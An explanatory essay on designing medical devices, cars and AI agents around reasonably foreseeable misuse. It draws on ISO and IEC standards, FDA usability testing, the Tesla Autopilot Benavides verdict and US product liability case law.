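# Designing AI Deployments Around Foreseeable Misuse

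## What is foreseeable misuse, and how does it differ from intended use?

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a product that its maker did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The idea comes from product safety, where engineers and regulators expect makers to plan for how people will actually use a product, including some uses that the instructions forbid. EU lawmakers have since written the term into the AI Act, and companies that release AI models now face the same question of how to plan for predictable misuse.

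Sharing a blood lancet is an everyday example of foreseeable misuse. People with diabetes use this small blade to prick a fingertip and draw a drop of blood for a glucose meter. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, describes a patient who shares a lancet with family members despite instructions to use it only once. Sharing can spread hepatitis B and other blood-borne infections.

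The family ignored the instructions they had, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has still asked makers to guard against such misuse. *Blood Lancet Labeling* (2010) recommended that makers of reusable lancet devices tell users never to share them with anyone, "even a family member". *Medical Devices; General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Blood Lancets* (2021) went beyond labels by requiring makers of lancets for a single patient to get clearance before sale. If a lancet has a built-in safety feature, tests must show that the feature permanently disables the blade after one use. Makers may still sell single-use lancets without that feature if they carry a prominent warning. Several commenters objected that the evidence of infection came from professional care, not homes. The FDA accepted that the data came from healthcare settings but held that the risk exists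 wherever people use a lancet, so the case for home users rests on inference.

It is easy to predict that people will ignore the words "single use." In *Skin-related adverse events and their associated factors among Diabetic patients*, 398 of 428 patients on insulin (93%) acknowledged reusing syringe needles. *Access, awareness, and risk* attributes the habit to convenience, misconceptions and cost, and finds it common despite clear guidance. A manufacturer interviewed for *Understanding sharps injuries in home healthcare* cited patients who had used insulin syringes up to 20 times. These figures concern needles and syringes rather than lancets, and reuse is not the same as sharing. Still, a lancet maker who knows them can hardly expect a line in the instructions to determine how a household uses its lancets.

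### Four terms from two standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from two international standards for medical devices. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and usually cited as ISO 14971, sets out how a maker identifies hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and monitors the device after sale. *Medical devices* (2020), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as IEC 62366-1, covers usability engineering, which means designing and testing the user interface so that people can operate a device safely.

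*Intended use* is the use that a maker describes in its specifications, instructions and other information about the product. ISO lists the typical elements of this description, including the medical condition, the patients, the kind of user and the setting. The maker decides how narrow the description is, so if safety duties covered only intended use, a company could reduce them by rewriting its manual.

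*Use error* is a mistake or lapse by someone trying to use the product properly. The FDA defines it more exactly in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) as a user's action, or failure to act, that differs from what the maker expected and leads to a result that meets three conditions: the user did not expect it, device failure alone did not cause it, and it did or could lead to harm. Under IEC 62366-1, such errors can occur in *normal use*, meaning operation according to the instructions. A departure from the instructions is a use error only if the device then responds differently from what the maker intended or the user expected.

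The term means that the mistake is a problem of design and not only of the person, as it is in EU law. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives, explains in *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) that an "incident" with a device includes a use error due to its ergonomic features, such as a mismatch between the interface and the user's physical or medical condition. The manufacturer has to document such an error, as it would a malfunction.

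An act or omission counts as *abnormal use* only if it is conscious and deliberate, violates normal use, and is beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the user interface. IEC gives reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples. The Johner Institute finds it a mystery why the committees put controllability into the definition, but the condition stops a maker from calling conduct abnormal just because it was deliberate. The maker first has to ask whether a reasonable change to the interface would have prevented it.

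ISO 14971 first defined *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in its 2019 edition. Two notes widen the definition to cover the predictable behaviour of all types of users, lay and professional, and both intentional and unintentional misuse.

### How the two standards divide the ground

These definitions only partly overlap. ISO 14971 classifies conduct by whether the manufacturer could predict it, while IEC 62366-1 classifies it by what the person intended and whether changes to the interface could still reduce the risk. According to the Johner Institute, usability engineering assumes a "good user", who forgets, overlooks or misunderstands something, while risk management must also consider a "bad user", who ignores the safety instructions or skips required training. The same act can therefore be abnormal use under IEC 62366-1 and reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971.

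In its guidance on applying the risk standard, ISO (2020) describes a case similar to the lancet. A maker designs a device for one use, predicts that some people will try to reuse it, and puts warnings in the documentation. Usability tests show that users know the correct use and understand the risk, but that some are likely to disregard the warnings and reuse the device anyway. That deliberate reuse can count as abnormal use, and the usability process goes no further because the interface cannot control it. As part of risk management, the maker still analyses the risk from reuse, compares it with its criteria for acceptable risk, and may have to add protection outside the interface.

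The Johner Institute classifies the shared lancet the same way. The maker must address the sharing in its risk analysis under ISO 14971 but need not describe a "use scenario" for it under IEC 62366-1. This is open to dispute, because a blade that locks after one puncture stops the sharing. If the lock counts as part of the interface, a reasonable means of control remained and the sharing was not yet abnormal use. A relative who borrows the lancet without knowing it is single-use has made a mistake, which both standards cover.

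The institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables a ventilator's safety alarms because they are distracting. MD+DI's *Understanding Usability Standards for Medical Devices* reports that the annex of a related standard also lists deliberate disconnection of an alarm as abnormal use, which it describes as conduct the designer does not have to tolerate. Usability engineering therefore excludes the technician's action, but ISO 14971 covers it because silencing a distracting alarm is predictable behavior for hospital staff.

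MD+DI's phrase is also too generous to the designer. A note in IEC 62366-1 states that abnormal use does not relieve the maker of considering risk controls outside the user interface. For the ventilator, one such control might be a central monitor that sounds its own alarm when the bedside alarm goes silent.

There is some disagreement about what counts as abnormal use. Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* says that the FDA limits it to abuse and sabotage, while the IEC definition covers far more. But the FDA's own wording includes "violative or reckless use", so the difference between the two definitions looks smaller than that.

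### Malicious, careless and mistaken use

Writing about AI often uses "misuse" for very different kinds of conduct. A fraudster who has a model write convincing begging letters is using it maliciously. An accountant who knows the model makes arithmetic errors but sends its figures to a client unchecked is being careless. Someone who misunderstands a setting and shares a private document with the whole office has made an honest mistake.

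*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, distinguishes misuse from abuse by whether the user acts in good faith. This is more helpful than intention alone, since the fraudster and the accountant both act on purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse, deliberate or not, is use in good faith by someone with no unlawful purpose. Abuse is use in bad faith, and makers generally need not design for it, except in areas such as security. However, the document makes the distinction less clear by likening abuse to the IEC's abnormal use, which would group the distracted technician with saboteurs.

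This discussion is mainly about careless and mistaken use by ordinary people. It includes deliberate attackers only where the law or a safety argument groups them with those users. The distinction matters for design because an attacker who meets a barrier looks for a way around it, whereas a person in a hurry will often take the easiest path, and the maker can influence which path that is.

### Conceivable, foreseeable and foreseen

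Misuse is conceivable if somebody could imagine it, foreseeable if a maker who made a reasonable effort could predict it from the way people behave, and foreseen if the maker did predict it. The Johner Institute observes that many people equate "conceivable" with "foreseeable". A maker who did so would face an endless list of misuses, because almost any misuse is conceivable. The institute's example of misuse that no maker could reasonably foresee is a surgeon using a disposable scalpel, made for general surgery, in experimental micro-neurosurgery.

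Misuse can be foreseeable even if the company did not foresee it. A company that says nobody could have foreseen an accident may mean only that nobody at the company did. Whether its staff could have foreseen it depends on human behaviour and the evidence within their reach, not on what they discussed or recorded. The FDA makes this distinction in its list of situations that lead to use-related hazards. One entry covers uses that the maker "could have anticipated but did not consider", and another covers inappropriate uses that the maker anticipated and could have guarded against, but did not.

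More misuse becomes foreseeable with experience. According to the FDA, many use errors are not predicted until someone observes simulated use of the device. ISO (2020) likewise expects manufacturers to get better at anticipating misuse over a product's life, first from simulated use and then from actual use. It lists ordinary causes of misuse: poor working culture, a weak sense of the risk, limited knowledge of the consequences, and unclear procedures.

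The Johner Institute holds that an action is reasonably foreseeable if it has occurred once. That is stricter than ISO's definition, since one freak event hardly makes behaviour "readily predictable". But it is a sound rule for deciding what to investigate, and it would cover even the scalpel example after the first report.

### An AI agent on a work computer

A *provider* develops an AI model or system and makes it available. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses it for its staff or customers. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending email or buying things. Many agents show *permission prompts*, which are requests for the user to approve a specific action before it runs. A provider may justify a release with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way.

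Suppose a provider sells an agent for office work. The instructions tell users to confine it to one project folder, approve each command, and not give it full access to the computer. An employee gives it full access, and the agent deletes files that the whole department needs. Both standards govern medical devices and apply here only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because ISO 14971 counts damage to property as harm and gives data as an example. How to classify the case depends on how the agent got that access.

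| What the employee did | Kind of conduct | Under IEC 62366-1 | Under ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a setting and believed the agent could reach only one folder | Honest error | Use error, covered | Covered if predictable |
| Knew the warning and gave full access to save time | Careless use | Abnormal use, left out, if no reasonable interface control remains | Covered if predictable |
| Wanted the agent to copy colleagues' private files | Malicious use | Abnormal use, left out, on the same condition | Covered if predictable |

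The employee who wanted to save time acted like the technician with the ventilator alarm. This conduct is called *reckless delegation*, which means giving an agent wide authority with little review, despite knowing or having been told that this is risky. If the provider's instructions had recommended full access for the job, the employee would have been following the intended use, and the lost files would count as a product failure. If the employer's IT department had switched on full access for everyone, the careless act would be the deployer's, and the employee might not know about it.

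Use errors can be hard to distinguish from abnormal use. An employee might leave the agent's approval prompts on but, by the fiftieth of the day, approve them without reading them. This would be a use error if the employee's attention lapsed and might be abnormal use if they chose not to read, but the agent's logs would look the same in both cases. A provider applying the test in ISO 14971 does not have to determine which occurred, because it can predict both.

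## How do makers of medical devices and cars design for predictable human error?

Makers of medical devices use usability engineering, which Americans usually call human factors engineering, to look for dangerous user mistakes before a product goes on sale. Testing a device with fifteen people will expose most of its confusing controls. Carmakers have faced a harder problem since they began selling systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watch, because such a test will not show how a driver behaves after the car has steered itself without trouble for three months.

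The FDA's human factors guidance describes the medical process in detail. The agency revised it in August 2026, for the first time since 2016. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) says the revision aligns terms with current standards and leaves the agency's core expectations unchanged. Research Collective, a consultancy, also finds the process largely the same. It reports that the agency's definition of abnormal use now closely follows the IEC's, so the old disagreement about how much the two differ now matters little.

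A companion guidance from May 2026 covers what makers should send the FDA before selling a device. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that makers had not always known which device types needed user tests in their applications.

### Users, tasks and harms

A maker begins by describing who will use the device, where, and with what controls. The FDA counts the people who install, clean and repair a device as users, along with patients and nurses. Relevant traits include eyesight, dexterity, memory, reading level and willingness to learn. Diabetes can damage the eyes, for example, so some of the people who most need a glucose meter would struggle to read a faint display. The setting matters too, because a noisy ward can drown out an alarm, and people can easily pick up the wrong device in a room with several models of it.

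Next the maker divides the use of the device into tasks. For a glucose meter, the agency lists seven: insert the test strip, prick a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the number, interpret it, and decide what to do. At each step a user might fail to see something, misunderstand it, or do it wrong. The maker asks what could cause each mistake, what harm could follow, and how a different design might prevent the mistake or limit the harm.

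Engineers have two standard methods for predicting user errors. *Failure mode and effects analysis* starts with a user's action and asks how it could go wrong. *Fault tree analysis* starts with a hazard and works back to the actions that could produce it. Makers also learn about mistakes people have already made with similar products from complaint files, sales staff and the agency's public database of device problems. Neither method involves watching a real user, so makers still need user tests to find the errors that analysts miss.

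The maker then marks the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or skipped them. Risk analysis normally combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but the FDA puts more weight on severity here because makers can seldom estimate the probability of a use error in advance. A maker therefore cannot leave a dangerous task off the list by guessing that few users will get it wrong. The agency also asks makers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as far as possible, including use by unintended users.

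### Why warnings come last

Once a maker knows the critical tasks, it can choose among three kinds of risk control. The FDA takes their order from ISO 14971 and ranks them by effectiveness:

| Order | Kind of control | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design | A connector that fits only the right part; removing a feature that people select by mistake |
| 2 | Protective measures | Guards, interlocks, low-battery alerts, warning screens |
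| 3 | Information for safety | Cautions in the manual, training |

The agency gives the example of a dialysis machine with identical connectors for fresh and used fluid. A user who swaps the two containers could give the patient toxic therapy. The maker could make the labels more distinctive or fit different connectors so that nobody can join the wrong parts. In the agency's example, only the new labels need another round of user testing, presumably because the new connectors make the mistake impossible.

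Warnings and training come last because users may forget their training, overlook a warning when it matters, or not have the manual at hand. If a validation test reveals serious errors, the FDA will not accept a promise of better instructions or "additional training" unless the maker has data showing that the change works. Makers should still supply warnings where a design change cannot remove the hazard entirely.

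The second and third levels are harder to separate than they look in the table. A warning screen counts as a protective measure, while the same words in a manual count as information. Calling the screen protective seems generous when a user can dismiss it with one tap, as people can with many AI permission prompts. Alarms also lose their value when they sound too often. In another of the agency's examples, a user ignores a real overheating warning because the device has given so many false ones. Possible remedies include reducing false alarms, strengthening the warning in the manual and adding training. Under the agency's ranking, the maker should start by reducing false alarms.

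### Testing with small groups

During development, makers run *formative evaluations*, informal tests to improve an unfinished design. A participant might talk through each step with a mock-up, or use a prototype on a manikin while staff watch. The maker then changes the design and tests again. Company employees may take part at this stage, though the FDA cautions that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it.

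The final *validation test* has stricter rules. Participants must represent the real users and perform every critical task on the finished design, in realistic conditions. The agency recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group, so at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients. Participants get only the training real users would get, then wait before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. They may consult the instructions, but staff don't tell them to. Staff record errors and "close calls", in which the user recovers before any harm results, and afterwards ask each participant what happened.

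These interviews can reveal causes that observation misses. In one hypothetical test, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two other participants who made no error say the same. The maker redesigns the screen, and in a second test nobody makes the mistake.

Some errors persist after a redesign. The FDA describes meter users who skipped a disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, although they had read the warning and understood the risk of infection. They explained, "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept this *residual risk*, the risk that remains after protective measures, because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the benefits of the meter outweigh the danger. Makers may not use that reasoning to leave a serious flaw for the next version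 when they could fix it now.

### What fifteen testers can show

The case for 15 testers rests on probability. If a share *p* of users make a particular error, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen testers all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 20% of users make the error, 15 testers will reveal it with probability 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96.5%.

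| Share of users who make the error | Chance that 15 testers reveal it | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 79.4% | 29 |
| 5% | 53.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

Small tests can find common problems but can't reliably rule out rare ones. A test with 15 users has about a one in twenty chance of missing an error that 18% of users make. A dangerous error that 1% of users make would probably not appear in a validation test of that size, but if a million people used the device, 10,000 of them would make it.

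The FDA bases its minimum partly on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who watched 60 people use one piece of software. Samples of 15 from that group found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. But the known problems were those the 60 people had encountered, and an error that 1% of users make had only a 45% chance of appearing among them.

The FDA doubts that any formula can give the correct number of testers, because people differ in skill and one problem can lead to another. Differences between users would not upset the calculation if the testers were a random sample, but in practice they are volunteers. A test that happens to recruit few people with poor eyesight will miss the errors that poor eyesight causes. For these reasons the FDA does not treat the validation test as a measurement of error rates, and sets no numerical pass mark. The test is meant to find which parts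 of an interface cause trouble and why.

Testers also learn little about habits from a session in a conference room. Participants may take unusual care because someone is watching, and they have had no time to learn which steps they can skip without consequences. The FDA recommends testing in actual use when simulation is inadequate, as it may be for a home dialysis machine, and warns against relying only on users' own accounts.

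Makers therefore have to keep monitoring their devices after sale, through complaints, incident reports and observation of people at work. When a maker changes a device in response, the agency suggests showing testers the old and new versions together and asking whether the new one could cause any other difficulty.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Automation can change people's behaviour slowly, in ways that a short test will miss. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways in which people deal with it:

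- *Use* means choosing to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* means relying on it too much, for example by failing to monitor it.
- *Disuse* means neglecting it, often after false alarms.
- *Abuse* means automating a job without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the machine.

In this scheme, users commit misuse, while designers and managers commit abuse. "Misuse" is narrower here than in product safety because it covers only excessive reliance. Ignoring the overheating alarm, as the user did, counts as disuse.

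Excessive reliance often takes the form of *complacency*, which means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with a simple flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Volunteers caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures. Complacency thus came from having other work to do alongside a machine that seemed dependable. A driver using a phone in a partly automated car is in roughly the same position.

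Rare events are hard to spot even when someone is looking for them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for tools, much as an airport screener searches luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

As a machine improves, each remaining failure becomes more likely to go unnoticed, but better automation can still be safer overall. If failures became ten times rarer while the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, the number of missed failures would fall by more than half. Those percentages come from image searches, not driving, so they only illustrate the trade-off. A carmaker would have to measure how often its own system fails and how often drivers miss those failures, rather than assume that drivers will catch them.

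The automotive standard for this problem is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448. Unlike the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning electronics, it covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous, because their sensors or software cannot handle some situation or because people misuse them in foreseeable ways. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway system in a town, can trigger dangerous behaviour by the car. Indirect misuse, such as looking away from the road, makes it harder for the driver to prevent a crash.

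Under ISO 21448, a carmaker sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether it already knows about them. It redesigns the system to handle the known hazards and searches for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. It keeps searching after the car is sold. The standard does not cover deliberate tampering with the system.

### How drivers used Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot became the best-known test of these ideas. The version at issue in court combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, meaning that the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at all times. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reports that Tesla has argued its cars are safe if drivers pay attention, and that its technology prevents crashes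 when they use it correctly.

The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let people switch it on elsewhere. The car estimated attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which does not show where the driver is looking. Drivers who ignored repeated alerts got a "strikeout" and lost Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

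According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a Florida driver named George McGee often got around that penalty by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on again. He had 23 strikeouts in three months of ownership, many less than ten minutes apart. Tesla's systems recorded this conduct, so the company had a record of actual misuse and not just reason to foresee it, but it did not significantly restrict his use of the feature or give him more training.

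Tesla's marketing gave drivers reasons to overrate the system. Tesla said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. In a large fleet, 7% is many drivers. McGee said he knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he still expected it to stop for a parked car.

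### What investigators found and what the recall changed

Two US agencies examined the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls.

In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation and that the system's design had let him disengage for long periods. As the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recounts, the board urged six manufacturers, including Tesla, to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether a driver was engaged. The first is a safe-design measure and the second a protective one. Tesla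 did not respond to the board. It told the court that NHTSA had ultimately rejected the recommendations.

NHTSA's later investigation found a mismatch in Autopilot between "weak usage controls and high control authority". The car did much of the driving, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on them were too lax. The regulator also criticised the name, which it thought might lead people to trust the system too much, and noted that other companies generally used words like "assist". When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role.

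In December 2023, Tesla began what it described as a voluntary recall of about two million cars. It consisted of a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when people used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to suitable roads, the stronger control the NTSB had recommended.

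NHTSA soon opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate. According to the court, NHTSA told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes after the update, 14 of which involved front-end collisions or drivers who had accidentally switched Autosteer off. NHTSA also observed that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The update did not end the problem, but determining whether it helped would require comparing the number of crashes per mile driven before and after it.

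Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the people who sued Tesla, thought the suspension rule would "probably" have barred McGee from using Autopilot on the day he crashed. Her judgement is about one driver, but it shows why closing the loophole mattered more than adding another on-screen message.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving a Model S on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit, two-lane rural road in Key Largo. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

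The main question in the case was how much of this Tesla should have prevented. Tesla's best argument was that McGee had overridden the cruise control himself and had been shown a message that the car would not brake. He admitted that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. Expert witnesses for Benavides's family and Angulo conceded that McGee might have reached for a phone in any car, and that keeping Autopilot off such roads would not have stopped him from speeding.

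However, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. The plaintiffs also pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. McGee had his hands on the wheel when he crashed, and the court called this "precisely the problem" with a sensor that checks hands and not attention. Under ISO 21448, which was published later, using the system on the wrong road was direct misuse and looking away was indirect misuse.

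In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She allowed the claim about warnings partly because a driver might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

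Earlier juries had tended to side with Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that jurors found Tesla not to blame in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides was a bystander who had never agreed to any terms or read any warning.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. This was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

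Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive award.

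The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the business case against the verdict. The plaintiffs faulted Tesla for omitting limits on where Autopilot works, cameras that watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these safeguards were not standard in 2019, that no car of that year could have prevented the crash, and that makers will abandon useful safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. It also warns that cars with broader automatic braking might stop for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind.

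That last objection is serious because a safeguard can create its own hazard. But it applies to braking, and is a weak argument against limiting where Autopilot works or monitoring the driver better. Super Cruise weakens the claim that restricting a system to certain roads was impractical in 2019, although one competitor offering a feature does not make it standard in the industry.

Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury, including a suit in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Drivers also continue to override Autopilot. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 that struck a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman after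 its driver pressed the accelerator all the way down.

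## When is a maker legally answerable for misuse it could have predicted?

In most US states, a maker can be liable for an injury that involved misuse if the product was defective and the maker should have expected that kind of misuse. Even when the misuse was predictable, the injured person has to show a defect in the design or warnings. Courts disagree most about cases in which the user ignored a clear warning.

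Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, which judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises this law in its Restatements. Under Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), sellers are liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they took every care. The Third Restatement (1998) set separate rules for design and warnings. Courts don't have to follow either one; Pennsylvania courts, for example, declined to adopt the Third Restatement, though some of its principles influenced them.

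### How courts judge a design

If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake line, it has a manufacturing defect. A design defect affects every car of the model. A failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger they would not recognise for themselves. Arguments about misuse usually concern design or warnings.

Open Casebook's *Products Liability* describes two main tests that courts use to judge a design. The *consumer-expectation test* requires a product to be as safe as ordinary buyers expect, while the *risk-utility test* requires its design to strike a good balance between risks and benefits. A product can pass one and fail the other. In a car-crash case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Class 9*, California's Supreme Court held that consumer expectations cannot settle a question beyond users' common experience, and that juries should weigh risks and benefits in such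 cases. Few people have a settled idea of how safely an AI agent should handle a company's files, so courts seem more likely to apply the risk-utility test to agents.

Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors weigh how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once the injured person proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Third Restatement is less favorable to injured people, who in most design cases must show that a reasonable, safer alternative was available at the time of sale. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the text, calls this the Restatement's most controversial requirement.

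To illustrate the weighing with invented numbers, suppose a million people use an agent that can delete files, and each year one user in a thousand carelessly lets it delete something worth $500. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. A recovery folder that saved 90% of those files would prevent $450,000 of it. If the folder cost $100,000 a year, it would be a strong candidate for a safer design, but if it cost $5 million, the maker would have the better argument for leaving it out. Juries don't have to do this arithmetic, and they may give more weight to one terrible injury than to many small losses.

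A maker can't win simply by showing that its competitors also left the safeguard out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The case weakens the Chamber of Commerce's argument, made in support of Tesla, that other carmakers had not adopted the missing safeguards in 2019, although common practice is still evidence of what was reasonable.

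### The speeding driver

Most courts now extend a maker's duty to uses it could reasonably foresee. Early product liability law was narrower. In 1963, California's Supreme Court referred to a product "unsafe for its intended use", and Section 402A excluded injuries from mishandling or excessive use.

A Louisiana crash shows how far a maker's legal responsibility for predictable misuse can extend. In June 1976, Shelby Leleux was driving his new Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles per hour on a back road when the tread came off a rear tyre. He died and his passenger was seriously injured. Ford had fitted the car with a 425-horsepower engine and Goodyear tyres designed and tested for about 85 miles per hour. In Goodyear's own tests, about 10% of such tyres failed within half an hour at 95 to 100 miles per hour. The owner's manual called for high-speed tyres for continuous driving above 90,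 but did not state whether the Cougar had them.

Ford argued that this speed was misuse, outside the "normal use" that Louisiana law protected. Judge Reavley rejected the argument in *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), holding that "normal use" covers all reasonably foreseeable uses. Ford had marketed a powerful car to young drivers and should have expected some of them to drive it fast, even though speeding is illegal. The danger that the tread would separate was also less obvious than the general danger of speeding, which any driver would recognise. Ford could not blame Goodyear, because the tyre was not defective apart from its use on that car. Ford had created the risk by fitting the tyre to the car without an adequate warning.

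Leleux had also been drinking all night, and Ford argued that a drunk driver would have ignored any warning. Reavley called this speculation, because a good warning might have led Leleux to buy better tyres when he was sober. Makers can rarely prove what a careless person would have done with better information.

Other courts have been more lenient toward makers. *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, an older decision, held that a carmaker need not guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers". Louisiana's legislature later limited makers' liability to uses they could reasonably anticipate. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Lebouef*, recognised that lawmakers meant this standard to cover fewer uses than the old rule.

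Juries add further uncertainty. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, lists a young person who rocked a drinks machine until it fell on them, and a child who played with a petrol can that had no childproof cap. Some decision-makers have found each kind of misuse foreseeable, and others have not. A company can therefore predict misuse accurately and still not know how a court will judge it.

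### When a warning is enough

The two Restatements disagree on whether a warning can make up for a dangerous design. Under comment j to Section 402A, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Comment l to Section 2 of the Third Restatement requires a safer design if the maker can reasonably adopt one and a warning would leave significant risk. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on this conflict, quotes comment l's rule that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If no safer design is reasonably available, adequate warnings are normally enough. This approach is close to the FDA's ranking of risk controls. Human factors engineers would reject comment j's assumption that people will read and heed warnings.

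In 1995, the day after he bought a Ryobi mitre saw, Wilson Hood unscrewed its blade guards because they stopped him from cutting through a thick piece of wood. He finished the cut and kept working without the guards for about 20 minutes, until the blade flew off, cut off part of his thumb and gashed his leg. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards. Hood had read most of them, but thought the guards were only there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. He argued that Ryobi should have warned him the blade could come off.

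In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, Wilkinson (1999) ruled for the company under Maryland law. He wrote that a warning need only be reasonable, and that labels listing every possible accident become too long to read. Ryobi had sold thousands of the saws, and Hood could point to only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier. Wilkinson also rejected the claim that the design was defective, because Hood had altered the saw against clear instructions.

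But Wilkinson accepted that everyone has lapses of attention, and that a label telling people to be careful cannot replace a reasonable safeguard. In an earlier Maryland case, *Klein v. Sears*, warnings such as "never leave tool running unattended" were too vague to excuse selling a saw without guards. Hood lost because he had deliberately removed a safeguard that Ryobi had supplied.

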